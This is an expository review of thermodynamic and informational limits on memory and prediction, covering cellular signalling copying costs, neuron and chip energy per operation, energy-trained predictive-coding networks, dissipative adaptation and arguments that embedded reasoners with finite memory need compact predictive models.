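Less accurate sensors can be more efficient. After ten separately erased measurements, sensors that are wrong 25% of the time reach an efficiency of about 22%, nearly twice that of the more accurate ones, because their records contain less entropy to erase. The framework assumes that the agent already knows how reliable its sensors are and performs the Bayesian calculation reversibly, so it leaves out the energy needed to learn the model or run an ordinary computer.

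Goldt and Seifert (2017), in *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks*, had earlier derived a limit that does apply to learning a model. They studied a single artificial neuron that multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. A second neuron with fixed weights, the teacher, supplies the correct outputs for a series of examples. These examples push on the first neuron's weights, which also fluctuate with heat.

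Let I be the mutual information between the neuron's answer to a new input and the correct answer. Goldt and Seifert proved, for a single weight and in the limit of very many weights, that

I ≤ the dissipation of each weight, in units of kT.

A neuron that is wrong on 10% of new inputs has 0.368 nats of information about the correct answer. Each of its weights must therefore have dissipated at least 0.368 kT, and 10,000 weights at least 3,680 kT. Memorising examples doesn't increase this information unless it helps with new inputs.

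A neuron with one weight can come close to this limit if the examples' influence increases slowly to a high level. In a large network, each example pulls a given weight in a direction that depends on all the other inputs, so the weight never settles and keeps giving off heat after learning has stopped. The total dissipation grows indefinitely, and the bound becomes uninformative. Goldt and Seifert derived a sharper bound that excludes the heat needed to maintain this steady state. The three learning rules they tested all reached a maximum efficiency of about 20% by this measure. At that point, the information the weights share with the teacher's weights is about half the limit, and about 40% of that information is reflected in correct answers. Including the continuing heat would make the efficiency fall towards zero over time.

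The bound gives the minimum dissipation needed for learning, but a system can dissipate energy without learning. If the learning rate is too high under AdaTron, one of the three rules, the neuron's answers become almost random while its weights continue to give off heat. The bound also doesn't include the energy lost by using a wrong model, which Boyd and colleagues calculated. A system that learns a model and then uses it to extract work has both kinds of loss.

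### Records that add no value

A memory can also gain accurate information about the world without becoming more useful. Sudo (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Learning*, defines the value of a memory as how much more work a device can extract from future tasks when it can read the memory than the most it could extract without it. This value depends on which tasks are likely to come up.

In his main example, the memory starts with a perfect copy of one random bit, A. Half of the future tasks let the device extract work from A, and the other half from a second bit, B, about which the memory holds no information. The memory's value is therefore half of kT ln 2, or 0.347 kT. The device then copies n more random bits from its surroundings. These copies are accurate and add n ln 2 nats to the memory, but they contain no information about A or B, and no task lets the device act on the bits it copied.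 The memory's value stays at 0.347 kT however large n is.

The same records can become valuable if the device's tasks change. Suppose a third of the tasks use A, a third use B and a third let the device extract work from the copied bits. A memory with ten of those bits is then worth 2.54 kT, compared with 0.231 kT for a memory that holds only A. Sudo's results concern changes in a device's tasks, and he says they are not a theory of how well a model fitted to a sample predicts new data from the same source.

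## How far above these limits do cells, brains and computers operate?

The molecules that record signals inside a cell use a few times kT ln 2 for each copy they make. Neurons and computer chips use between hundreds of thousands and billions of times kT ln 2 for their basic operations. This gap affects how much the prediction result can explain. A nat of useless memory wastes at least 1 kT when the signal changes. That is a large part of the energy used by a device that needs 5 kT per operation, but negligible for one that needs 100 million kT.

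### Copying the state of a receptor

When a cell senses a chemical, proteins inside it called readouts gain or lose a phosphate group, which records which receptors are occupied. Ouldridge, Govern and ten Wolde (2015), in *The thermodynamics of computational copying in biochemical systems*, calculated how much energy this recording takes. In their model, an occupied receptor uses ATP to push any readout it meets towards the form with a phosphate, and an empty receptor pushes it towards the form without one. Each meeting copies the receptor's state correctly with probability s.

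If half the copied receptors are occupied, a copy moves the readout in the intended direction, net of moves the wrong way, in a fraction s − ½ of meetings. Each of these moves uses kT ln(s/(1 − s)), so the average energy per copy is

(s − ½) × kT ln(s/(1 − s)).

The theoretical minimum is kT times the mutual information between the copy and the receptor, the bound Sagawa and Ueda found for measuring and erasing together.

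| Accuracy of copy | Energy used | Minimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.42 kT | 0.19 kT | 2.2 |
| 95% | 1.32 kT | 0.49 kT | 2.7 |
| 99% | 2.25 kT | 0.64 kT | 3.5 |
| 99.995% | 5.00 kT | 0.69 kT | 7.2 |

The figures at 95% are the same as those for the bead that followed a fresh coin toss at every tick, because each receptor the readout meets is likewise unrelated to the last one. The bottom row is the closest to a real cell. One molecule of ATP provides about 20 kT. If the two directions share this equally, each move uses 10 kT, about one copy in 22,000 is wrong, and a copy takes about seven times kT ln 2.

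The network can't reach the minimum because its driving force is constant. An ideal device would start with both forms of the readout equally stable, then slowly make one more stable. To do this, a cell would have to vary its concentrations of ATP and related molecules, which it also uses for many other processes, during every measurement. Ouldridge and colleagues proved that adding steps or parallel pathways can't improve the trade-off between accuracy and energy as long as the fuel supply is steady. But the network can copy faster without using more energy per copy.

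A cell could get more information from its fuel by copying less accurately. Copies that are 80% accurate provide 0.46 nats per kT, compared with 0.14 nats per kT for copies driven by the full free energy of ATP. But the cell would then need more copies, which require more readout proteins to hold them and more time to make. Landauer's bound doesn't include the extra proteins or time.

### Counting molecules

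Copying is one step in a longer process that amplifies the signal until the whole cell responds. In *Energetic costs of reaching the physical limits of sensing*, Alonso, Kirkegaard and Endres (2026) estimated the energy this whole process uses in *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that crawls up chemical gradients. The cell estimates the gradient's direction by comparing how many molecules arrive at its front and back. Molecules arrive at random, so the estimate is noisy. If the cell captures N molecules, and N is a small fraction of those it could catch, the error in the estimated change in concentration over one cell radius is about 2/√(3N) of the average concentration. With 800 molecules the error is about 4%, and halving it takes four times as many molecules.

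Alonso and colleagues fitted this theory to measurements of how well the amoeba steers and inferred that the amoeba captures only about 0.25% of the molecules that a perfectly absorbing cell would. In the weakest gradients it can follow, this is tens to hundreds of molecules in a four-second measurement. Registering and amplifying each capture takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 kT, or 140 to 1,400 times kT ln 2. At the upper figure, a thousand captures use 50,000 molecules of ATP. The whole cell uses 100 million to a billion ATP molecules per second, an estimated 1% to 5% of them for sensing by its receptors, so the measurement takes at most about 1% of the sensing budget. The small number of captured molecules therefore limits the cell's accuracy far more than energy does.

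That conclusion applies to gradients the cell can barely detect. To steer almost as well as possible in the shallowest gradients tested, it would need to capture about 100,000 molecules. Capturing them at 1,000 kT each would use 5 million molecules of ATP, slightly more than the lowest estimate of the sensing budget for four seconds. Energy could therefore limit a cell that needed near-perfect steering, although the 1,000 kT per capture is the least certain number in the calculation.

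### Neurons and chips

In 1998, Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson used recordings from the blowfly's eye to estimate that sending one bit across a chemical synapse takes about 10,000 molecules of ATP, and that sending one as a voltage along a cell takes a million to ten million. In 2001, David Attwell and Laughlin estimated the energy used by a spike, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends to others. In the rodent cortex, one spike takes around 700 million molecules of ATP by their estimate, including its effects at thousands of synapses. Most of this energy goes into pumping back the ions that cross cell membranes during signalling.

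The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to the survey *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025). That power could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at Landauer's bound at body temperature. It could support only about 3 × 10¹¹ spikes per second at Attwell and Laughlin's figure for the energy used per spike in rodents.

Computer chips are in a similar range. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre processor in wide use in 2025, is rated at about 1,000 watts and 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit arithmetic operations per second. That is 0.44 trillionths of a joule per operation, or about 150 million times kT ln 2. Each operation involves many logic gates, so the energy per gate is much lower. Moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. Reading one bit from the memory stacked beside such a processor takes roughly 4 trillionths of a joule.

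| Operation | Energy | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a receptor's state, driven by ATP | 5 kT | 7 |
| Registering one captured molecule (amoeba) | 100 to 1,000 kT | 140 to 1,400 |
| Sending one bit across a synapse (blowfly) | 10⁴ ATP | 300,000 |
| Sending one bit along a neuron (blowfly) | 10⁶ to 10⁷ ATP | 30 to 300 million |
| One spike and its synaptic effects (rodent) | 7 × 10⁸ ATP | 20 billion |
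| One 16-bit arithmetic operation (processor) | 0.44 × 10⁻¹² J | 150 million |
| Reading one bit from nearby memory | 4 × 10⁻¹² J | 1.4 billion |

The rows don't rank the systems by efficiency, because some operations accomplish more than others. A spike carries a signal over a distance to thousands of cells, whereas the receptor and its readout have to touch.

Chips waste energy for much the same reason as the copying network does, because they use a fixed driving force. A gate switches by connecting a wire to a supply at constant voltage V, and charging a wire of capacitance C this way loses ½CV² as heat. For a wire a few thousandths of a millimetre long, with a capacitance of 10⁻¹⁵ farads at 0.7 volts, the loss is about 85,000 times kT ln 2, whatever logical operation the gate performs. The DRAM cell that Shimizu and colleagues tested lost only about six times Landauer's bound because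 its two states differed by a few electrons. Commercial memory moves far more charge so that it can work quickly with few errors.

Less energy is lost if the supply voltage rises gradually. If the ramp lasts a hundred times as long as the wire's natural charging time, the loss falls to about a fiftieth, by the same rule that makes slow erasure of a bead more efficient. A reversible chip combines these ramps with logic that never discards a value abruptly, so the charge can flow back to the supply. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported tests of a silicon chip that recovered part of its switching energy this way. Even a B200 that recovered nine tenths of its energy would still use about 15 million times kT ln 2 per operation.

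Hardware designed around physical memory would also need energy for speed and reliability. In *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory*, Rooke, Krotov and colleagues (2026) analysed networks of two-state units that restore a stored pattern from a damaged copy by settling into a low-energy state. They found trade-offs between dissipation, accuracy and speed. Networks in which more units interact at once can store many more patterns, but need more power to run at the same speed.

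### Do cells store what predicts best?

A bacterium has a limited supply of proteins and ATP to track a changing environment. In *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction* (2023), Tjalma, Galstyan and colleagues asked which information about the past it should keep. They compared how much information the output of the cell's signalling network holds about the whole past signal with how much it holds about the signal at a chosen future time. The information bottleneck method gives an upper limit on the second quantity, the predictive information, for a given amount of the first.

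If a signal's future depends only on its present value, a network reaches that limit by copying the present value instantly, since older values don't improve the prediction. The copying network that Ouldridge and colleagues studied could in principle do this, but its readouts would have to be rewritten ever faster, and the power they use would grow without limit.

Even with unlimited ATP, instant copying would not be the best strategy, because it uses proteins inefficiently. Suppose a cell can make 10,000 proteins. With instant copying, it does best with 5,000 receptors and 5,000 readouts, which give at most 5,000 independent samples of the signal. If the readouts instead collect samples over nine times the period for which a receptor's state stays correlated, each receptor can supply ten independent samples. The cell then needs only 909 receptors and can use the other 9,091 proteins as readouts,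 for up to about 9,090 samples. This balance between receptors and readouts follows a principle that Christopher Govern and Pieter Rein ten Wolde published in 2014.

The drawback of averaging is that some samples are old by the time the cell uses them. *Theory for the optimal detection of time-varying signals in cellular sensing systems* divides the cell's error into a sampling error, from having too few good samples, and a dynamical error, from relying on the past to estimate the present. The best averaging time balances the two. Tjalma and colleagues found that the network with the most predictive information for the resources it uses lies below the information bottleneck limit. It has more predictive information than the instant copier, but a smaller share of what it stores is predictive. Saving resources therefore leads the cell to store more nonpredictive information.

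They then applied the theory to *Escherichia coli*, which swims up gradients of nutrients. To do this, the bacterium must predict whether the concentration is about to rise or fall, and the most useful clue is the current rate of change. Its receptors estimate this rate with two reactions. Nutrient binding quickly lowers a receptor's activity, and the slower addition of methyl groups restores it over about ten seconds. The slow reaction acts as a memory of the recent average concentration, and the receptor's activity reflects the difference between the present concentration and that average. A shorter memory would give a more up-to-date rate of change, but also a weaker signal that noise in the cell could mask.

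With the measured memory time and about 10,000 components, the calculated network is close to optimal in gradients where the concentration changes by less than about 20% per millimetre. In steeper gradients, the real bacterium stores more information about the past than the optimal network would, but predicts less. Tjalma and colleagues conclude that evolution has tuned the system for shallow gradients.

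This is good evidence that the network's design suits prediction, but weaker evidence of why it evolved. Nobody knows the statistics of the signals that *E. coli* meets in nature, and the researchers inferred which conditions the network is tuned for by finding where it performs closest to the optimum. They also point out that predictive information may not be what matters for survival. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) compares the information that reaches a bacterium with the information visible in its swimming, and finds a ratio close to an earlier figure of about 1%. Much of the available information therefore never affects what the cell does.

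### Networks trained to save energy

A more direct test is to train a system to save energy and see whether it learns to predict. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) did this with simulated networks in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input, suppresses whatever it predicted correctly, and passes on mainly the errors. Models of it usually have the wiring for this built in, and Ali and colleagues wanted to know whether it would develop on its own.

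Their network had 784 units, one for each pixel of a small image of a handwritten digit. It received ten images in numerical order, starting from a random digit, with 0 following 9. Each unit received the brightness of its pixel, x, plus feedback, p, from the other units' previous outputs. Training adjusted only the connections between units, to minimise the average size of the total input, |x + p|. The researchers used this average as a proxy for the energy of both spikes and synaptic signals.

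Ten networks trained in this way learned to suppress the digit that was about to appear, and did so more precisely as a sequence went on. On average, about 17 units specialised in carrying predictions, and 552 in responding when a digit appeared out of order. When the researchers disabled the prediction units, energy use no longer fell after the second image, but disabling the same number of other units had little effect. The results were similar with colour photographs, although far fewer units specialised.

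The main difficulty is that minimising this energy measure already requires predicting the input. The total input |x + p| is smallest when the feedback p equals −x, which is the predicted input with its sign reversed. If a pixel has brightness 1 in 80% of the images that can come next and 0 in the rest, a feedback of −1 reduces the average total input from 0.8 to 0.2. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that there is "little to no difference" between minimising energy and predicting the input here. They argue that separate roles for prediction and error units still emerged without being imposed, which is a fair but narrower claim.

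The design also keeps training from changing the strength of the incoming signal. Otherwise, the network could save energy by not responding at all, like the bead in level dips. But even a network that has to respond need not make precise predictions. In the same study, networks trained to minimise their outputs and the size of their connections used broad inhibition, which suppresses activity without singling out the expected digit, and their energy use could be competitive.

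Two later studies extended the method. *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* (Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann, 2025) applied the same energy measure to natural scenes. The network received seven patches of a photograph in sequence, imitating the eye's jumps around a scene, along with the direction and length of each jump. It learned to suppress upcoming input by combining the successive jumps into an estimate of its position in the picture. A simple readout could recover over 90% of the variation in position. Disabling 22 of the network's 4,096 hidden units removed the benefit of the jump information. Networks trained to recognise objects, or to give similar responses to patches of the same scene, did not develop this estimate of position. The study is good evidence that a demand for prediction can produce complex internal models, but it has the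 same problem with its energy measure.

Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, trained networks of more realistic neurons, which communicate by spikes, to classify handwritten digits. They trained some of the networks to reduce an energy term as well. These networks spiked less and had weaker connections, but their error rate was 2.41%, compared with 1.83% for the networks without the energy term. They could also fill in a half-hidden digit when given its class, and responded differently when the class and the image disagreed, while the other networks did neither. But the energy term was the difference between two voltages in each neuron, one driven by signals from higher layers and the other mainly by the image. Zhang and colleagues note that one can also read it as a comparison between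 the two streams of signals. Here too, reducing the energy term rewards predictions that match the input.

Prediction can also develop with no energy term. Gupta and Tabas (2026), in *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, trained networks to recover the notes of Bach compositions from noisy versions, with no reference to future notes. They then froze the networks and tested whether a simple readout of their internal states could predict the next set of notes. With moderate noise, the readout did better than a simple model that knew the current notes exactly, so the networks must have kept useful information about earlier notes. With little noise, the networks did not need this information and showed no sign of keeping it. With heavy noise, they could not predict well, and neither could a network trained specifically to predict.

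In this case, the pressure to predict came from the need for accuracy, because knowing what is likely to come next helps a network interpret an unclear signal. Gupta and Tabas also question whether predictive coding saves energy in the brain, because sending the predictions uses energy too. Reviews disagree about this. *Bridging Brains and Machines* treats energy saving as a unifying explanation of predictive coding, whereas *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) describes the saving as still debated.

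### The bound or the cost of parts?

Energy constraints could favour prediction for two different reasons. First, there is the thermodynamic bound on useless memory. Second, signals, connections and proteins take energy to make and run, so a system saves energy by not using them for useless information. Studies of brains and trained networks often cite the 2012 theorem in support of their results, as Ali and colleagues do, but the savings they describe are of the second kind.

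The thermodynamic bound is unlikely to have shaped how brains and computers handle information. When a blowfly's synapse sends a bit with no predictive value, the signalling uses about 200,000 kT, while the minimum for holding that bit and letting it go out of date is 0.69 kT. The signalling energy varies for so many other reasons that natural selection could hardly act on a difference of 0.69 kT. The bound is also negligible for a processor that fetches a useless bit from memory. In the copying network, it is a substantial share of the total energy, about 37% at 95% accuracy and 14% at the full strength of ATP. Even there, a cell might save more energy by changing how many proteins it makes than by approaching the bound.

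The bound depends only on how much of the stored information is nonpredictive, whatever the memory is made of, whereas ordinary resource demands apply to predictive information too and their effect depends on which parts use the most resources. In Tjalma and colleagues' calculations, the best network with a limited number of proteins did not use its memory in the most predictive way. Ali and colleagues' simulations produced either targeted prediction or broad inhibition, depending on how the researchers measured energy. Both results fit ordinary resource demands better than a universal thermodynamic pressure.

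Systems ordinarily use much more energy than the thermodynamic minimum, and saving that energy can still be a strong reason to predict. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* argues that prediction follows directly from encoding any orderly sequence efficiently, because an efficient code uses few signals for what the receiver could have expected. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, propose more broadly that limits on energy, memory and time push both brains and artificial networks towards compressed, predictive representations. They restrict the claim to systems that survive by regulating themselves in an uncertain environment, excluding those that persist in other ways, such as by reproducing quickly. This restriction already assumes much of the link between survival and prediction. Their account is a framework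 with proposed tests, and energy is only one of the limits it relies on.

### Does matter tend to waste more?

Dissipative adaptation is the idea that matter driven by an outside energy source tends to settle into arrangements that have absorbed and dissipated a lot of work. If so, it is unclear why physics would favour efficient, predictive systems. Ueltzhöffer (2020) tries to reconcile dissipative adaptation with efficient prediction in *On the Thermodynamics of Prediction under Dissipative Adaptation*.

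The idea rests on a formula that Nikolay Perunov, Robert Marsland and Jeremy England published in 2016. It compares the chances that a driven system starting in one state will reach outcome A or outcome B within a given time. The ratio of the two probabilities is the product of three factors:

- the usual equilibrium factor, which favours the outcome with lower energy
- the chance of the reverse journey from A divided by the chance of the reverse journey from B, when the driving runs backwards
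- the average of exp(−W/kT) over the paths to B divided by the same average over the paths to A, where W is the work dissipated on a path.

If the first two factors equal one, and every path to A dissipates 3 kT while every path to B dissipates 1 kT, A is e², or 7.4, times as likely as B. The dissipation has to be consistent across paths to have this effect. Suppose half the paths to A dissipate 10 kT and the other half nothing. The average is 5 kT, but the dissipation factor is the same as if every path dissipated 0.69 kT, so B becomes slightly more likely than A.

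The formula doesn't show that matter generally tends to dissipate more. The first two factors rarely equal one, and a path that dissipates a lot is usually hard to reverse, so the second factor often offsets the third. In simulations, some driven systems organise themselves into states shaped by their history of dissipation, but this doesn't show that the effect is typical.

Ueltzhöffer answers that the two ideas compare different things. The second law favours a structure over no structure if the structure releases energy that would otherwise stay locked up. The structure must also capture enough of that energy to maintain itself. The minimum power it needs is set by how quickly it would begin to decay towards equilibrium if the driving stopped. If the energy flow can supply ten units of work and the structure needs nine, it can waste only one. It must then be efficient, although the world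 still dissipates more with the structure than without it.

He expects the margin to narrow as structures build on one another. The Sun releases nuclear energy, some organisms on Earth use the sunlight, and others feed on those organisms. Each level has a smaller difference in energy to exploit than the one before, but maintaining a structure doesn't necessarily take less work. The latest levels would then face the strongest pressure to be efficient and, by the 2012 theorem, to predict. He suggests this might explain why information processing, from the genetic code to fast nervous systems, appeared in stages.

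The argument removes the contradiction, since a system can increase total dissipation while wasting little of the energy it captures. The rest is conjecture. Ueltzhöffer offers no simulation and gives only qualitative reasons for expecting the margin to narrow. He proposes a test in which structures form around an energy source that varies in a partly predictable way and provides barely enough work to sustain them. Inferring prediction from efficiency also requires the usual condition that the structure has some memory of its surroundings.

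The measured energies don't show the pattern he expects either. Nervous systems evolved late, yet they use far more energy per bit than the copying networks found in bacteria. The comparison is imperfect, because neurons signal quickly over long distances and a brain can recover the energy it uses by helping the animal find food. But it gives no sign that later forms of information processing have moved closer to the thermodynamic limit.

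## Do these limits push a reasoner inside the world toward a small predictive model?

Several recent theories of intelligence give a physical reason for having a model of the world. In these theories, a reasoner has limited memory and energy, so it has to compress what it observes and keep mainly what helps it predict. The argument applies to embedded reasoners, which are physical parts of the world they model. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain embeddedness with two characters in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei plays a video game from the outside and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand, is made of the same material as the rest of it, and is smaller than it.

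### Counting states

Suppose the world has ten two-state parts, and three of them make up the reasoner. The reasoner has 2³, or 8, possible states, and the other seven parts have 2⁷, or 128. If all 128 arrangements can occur, each state of the reasoner has to stand for 16 of them on average. Whatever encoding it uses, the reasoner can hold at most 2.08 nats of information about the other seven parts, whose entropy can be as high as 4.85 nats.

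This argument works only if the reasoner is smaller than its surroundings, not just smaller than the whole world. A reasoner with six of the world's ten parts could record the other four exactly. But it couldn't also hold a complete description of itself because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, that description would be as big as the whole reasoner.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, proved a similar limit for agents that are programs running inside a larger computation. One such computation is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends on its immediate neighbours. An agent there would be a finite patch of cells. The number of states the patch can be in limits its capacity, so it can never produce some patterns of behaviour.

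A regular world is easier to encode. If the seven surrounding parts always matched one another, they would have only two arrangements, and the reasoner could record them with a single part. Demski and Garrabrant consider the extreme case of a small reasoner that knows the true laws of physics and the world's initial conditions. This is possible only if the initial conditions are simple. Under reversible laws, different present states come from different initial states, so an arbitrary initial state takes as much memory to record as an arbitrary present one.

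Even then, the reasoner would have to work out the consequences. A fully detailed simulation of the world would have to include the simulator, and it couldn't run ahead of the events it was predicting. So even with enough memory, the reasoner would have to approximate because it lacked computing time.

### How much can matter store?

The counting argument needs a finite number of states. If a bead's position could be set and read with unlimited precision, it could encode any number of digits, and a small part of the world could describe all the rest. A bound that Jacob Bekenstein published in 1981 rules this out. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/ħc nats, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a 1.5-kilogram ball of water, roughly the mass of a human brain, the limit is about 2.7 × 10⁴² bits.

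Ordinary thermodynamics gives a limit more than 10¹⁵ times lower. The entropy of that much water at room temperature is about 6 × 10²⁶ bits. Most of that isn't usable as memory, because thermal motion constantly rearranges the molecules and a lasting bit needs an energy barrier many kT high. A 30-terabyte hard disk holds 2.4 × 10¹⁴ bits, less than a trillionth of the water's entropy. The Bekenstein bound makes the number of states finite, but in practice other limits are much tighter.

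Energy also limits how often a reasoner can rewrite its memory. Resetting 6 × 10²⁶ random bits at 300 kelvin takes at least 1.7 million joules, about as much energy as a 20-watt brain uses in a day.

### Which details should go?

A reasoner with limited capacity has to leave something out, but the limit does not determine what. Suppose the world contains two independent fair bits, A and B, and the reasoner has one bit of memory. It could record A, or B, or whether the two match. Each choice stores one bit (0.693 nats), so the capacity limit gives no reason to prefer one. It also gives no reason to leave any memory empty.

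*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from three physical limits on any agent: finite memory, a finite rate of computation, and a finite channel to the environment. It first concludes that an agent can't maintain a one-to-one copy of the world, and the counting argument supports this. It also concludes that an agent has an incentive to find the lowest-entropy representation that preserves "causal utility", because high-entropy representations take more memory and energy. But an agent with spare memory saves nothing by leaving it empty, so this second conclusion depends on how much energy the extra information uses and on what counts as useful.

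A related idea comes from agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means to reason and act well. John Wentworth's *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* describes abstraction as discarding information while still reliably predicting some aspects of a system. Something other than memory size has to determine which aspects matter.

### The energy argument, step by step

The energy argument tries to supply what the capacity argument lacks. It has four premises and a conclusion:

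1. Memory is finite, so new records must eventually overwrite old ones.
2. Overwriting a record takes energy.
3. Records that don't help with prediction waste more energy.
4. Energy is scarce.
5. Therefore, evolution and designers favour lean predictive models.

Still and colleagues make a similar point in a summary of their 2012 paper. A large memory can reduce dissipation by improving prediction, but it also has a drawback, because erasing information increases dissipation.

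A reasoner with finite memory has to overwrite old records only if it keeps making new ones long enough to fill that memory. A 30-terabyte disk that receives a million bits per second takes more than seven years to fill.

The premise also applies more to records of experience than to the general rules for interpreting them. Fiderer and colleagues distinguish an agent's "adaptive" memory, which changes with each round, from its fixed "algorithmic" memory, which they compare to DNA. Their formula for the work an agent can extract includes only the adaptive memory. Much of what people normally call a model, such as knowledge of how weather systems behave, could be in the fixed memory. The energy used in each round gives no reason to keep that memory small.

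Landauer's bound supports the second premise, about overwriting, when the record is random and the reasoner has access to nothing correlated with it. But some updates erase nothing. Huang and colleagues examined an agent that extracts work from a quantum source and revises its beliefs about the source after each result. If the new belief and the latest result always determine the old belief, the agent can update its memory reversibly, with negligible extra energy. Otherwise, the update needs extra blank memory or an erasure.

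Even with reversible updates, a reasoner that keeps absorbing random data into a fixed amount of memory eventually has to pass the entropy on, either as heat or as disorder in something else.

**Nonpredictive records.** The third premise partly repeats the second. Suppose a reasoner perfectly copies a binary signal that flips with probability 0.1 at each tick, then stores the copy where the signal can no longer affect it. The copy goes out of date as the signal changes.

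| Ticks since copying | Information about the signal's present value (nats) | Free energy lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.325 kT |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.471 kT |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.638 kT |
| 20 | less than 0.001 | 0.693 kT |

The last column follows from the 2012 theorem, but it is also the minimum heat needed to erase the copy with the help of the signal's present value. After 20 ticks, that value is almost no help, so the loss from useless memory and the energy needed to erase the copy are the same 0.693 kT, and adding them would count it twice.

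The loss also happens only once. After 20 ticks, the copy holds almost no information about the signal's present value, so it adds almost nothing to the nonpredictive information at later ticks. A stable memory can then keep the copy for years without further loss. The bead in two dips, by contrast, loses energy at every tick because it keeps making new records that go out of date. The theorem therefore gives a reason to make fewer useless records, but no reason to limit how many old ones are kept.

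Whether energy is scarce depends on the reasoner's circumstances, and no theorem settles it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, imagine a hamburger that contains a million joules and is in one of two places. A system has time to visit only one of them. Finding out where the hamburger is takes at least kT ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and increases the expected gain by 500,000 joules. At the theoretical minimum, the system could also record and erase 10²⁶ useless bits and still gain energy on average. Real brains and chips use far more energy per bit, mainly because of how their parts work rather than because of this minimum, so useless records matter sooner for them.

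The theorems give the minimum losses of particular devices, but they don't describe any process that replaces wasteful devices with efficient ones. Evolution can make that replacement if the saved energy helps an organism survive or reproduce more than the discarded information would have, and a designer can make it deliberately. Either way, the result may not be a small memory, since some pattern generators need a larger memory to waste less energy.

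### Prediction and usefulness

A reasoner can perfectly predict something it has no use for. Kolchinsky and Wolpert address this by defining semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that the system needs in order to keep existing. To test for it, they scramble the correlations between system and environment in a model and calculate how well the system then survives. Their usual measure of survival is how low the system's entropy is after a chosen time, because an organism is alive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms.

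Moving rocks to different fields makes almost no difference to their condition a year later, so any information they hold about their fields has almost no value to them. A hurricane moved to a different patch of equally warm ocean also does about as well for the next hour. But if birds that have hidden food for the winter are moved to random forests, they can't find it and are more likely to die, so their memories of where they hid it are valuable.

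In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's worked example, food is in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which one. The agent starts with 1.61 nats of information. If the food is in any of the three middle places, the agent can eat it immediately, so it doesn't need to know which of the three has the food. Treating them as one place leaves 0.95 nats of semantic information, 59% of the total.

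The other 0.66 nats are useless, but they are perfectly predictive if the food stays where it is. The information about the food's location is then just as accurate at the next tick, so none of it is waste under the 2012 theorem. A reasoner that stored only information that predicts well would keep all 1.61 nats.

Semantic information depends on choices the scientist makes, including the time span and the measure of survival, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge. Scrambling a bird's memory wouldn't affect its survival over the next second, but it might be fatal over a year. They also note that low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system keeps its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

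Many goals also require information that has no effect on survival, such as facts about a puzzle someone is trying to solve. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reasonably argue that continued existence is almost always necessary for achieving other goals over time, but this doesn't determine which facts a reasoner needs for those goals.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that, for goals in general, modelling the utility of outcomes is the minimum needed to maximise expected utility. For example, a traveller choosing between two routes needs only one bit indicating which is better, not a map. That bit is predictive because it indicates how the two choices will turn out. Useful information always helps to predict the results of actions, but much of what a reasoner can predict has no bearing on any choice it will face.

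### Memories that might matter later

A reasoner that needs only one bit of information now may need much more later. Suppose there are ten independent yes-or-no facts, and someone will ask about one of them. If the reasoner knows in advance which one, it needs to store only one bit. If it doesn't know, it needs all ten bits to be sure of answering correctly. The 2012 theorem can't be used to assess this kind of memory because it covers prediction only one time step ahead.

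Wentworth used uncertainty about future tasks to repair a well-known argument that good control requires a model. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth calls this perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". The theorem shows that the best regulator, if it is also as simple as possible, always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. It doesn't show that the regulator reconstructs that state internally. In the 1980s, Valentino Braitenberg described simple vehicles that can steer towards a lamp without storing anything, because their light sensors directly control their motors.

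In Wentworth's version, the regulator observes some data, stores a summary of it, and learns only later which of many tasks it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, any change in what the data imply about the system will change the best action in at least one task. The smallest summary that always allows the best action must therefore contain the probability of each of the system's states given the data, which is a model in the ordinary sense.

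This is the clearest argument that limited memory can force a reasoner to have a model, but it assumes that the reasoner performs optimally on a wide range of tasks. An embedded reasoner may not have enough memory for the required summary, in which case it has to perform worse on some tasks, and the theorem doesn't determine which ones.

How long a reasoner keeps its memories also affects how large its model should be. *MemoWM* (2026) studies artificial agents that use a world model, a learned predictor of their environment, to compress records of their experience. The better the model predicts, the less each record has to contain, but the model also takes up storage. For the signal that flips with probability 0.1, a record takes 0.693 nats per symbol without the rule and 0.325 nats with it. If storing the rule takes 100 nats, it saves memory after 272 symbols. A refinement that takes another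 200 nats and saves 0.01 nats per symbol starts to save memory after 20,000 symbols.

*MemoWM* shows that the model that minimises total storage gets larger as the agent keeps more of its past. The method also accounts for both how likely a prediction is to be wrong and how much the error would affect later answers, so it can leave out a surprising detail that no later answer needs. The savings are in digital storage and don't depend on Landauer's bound.

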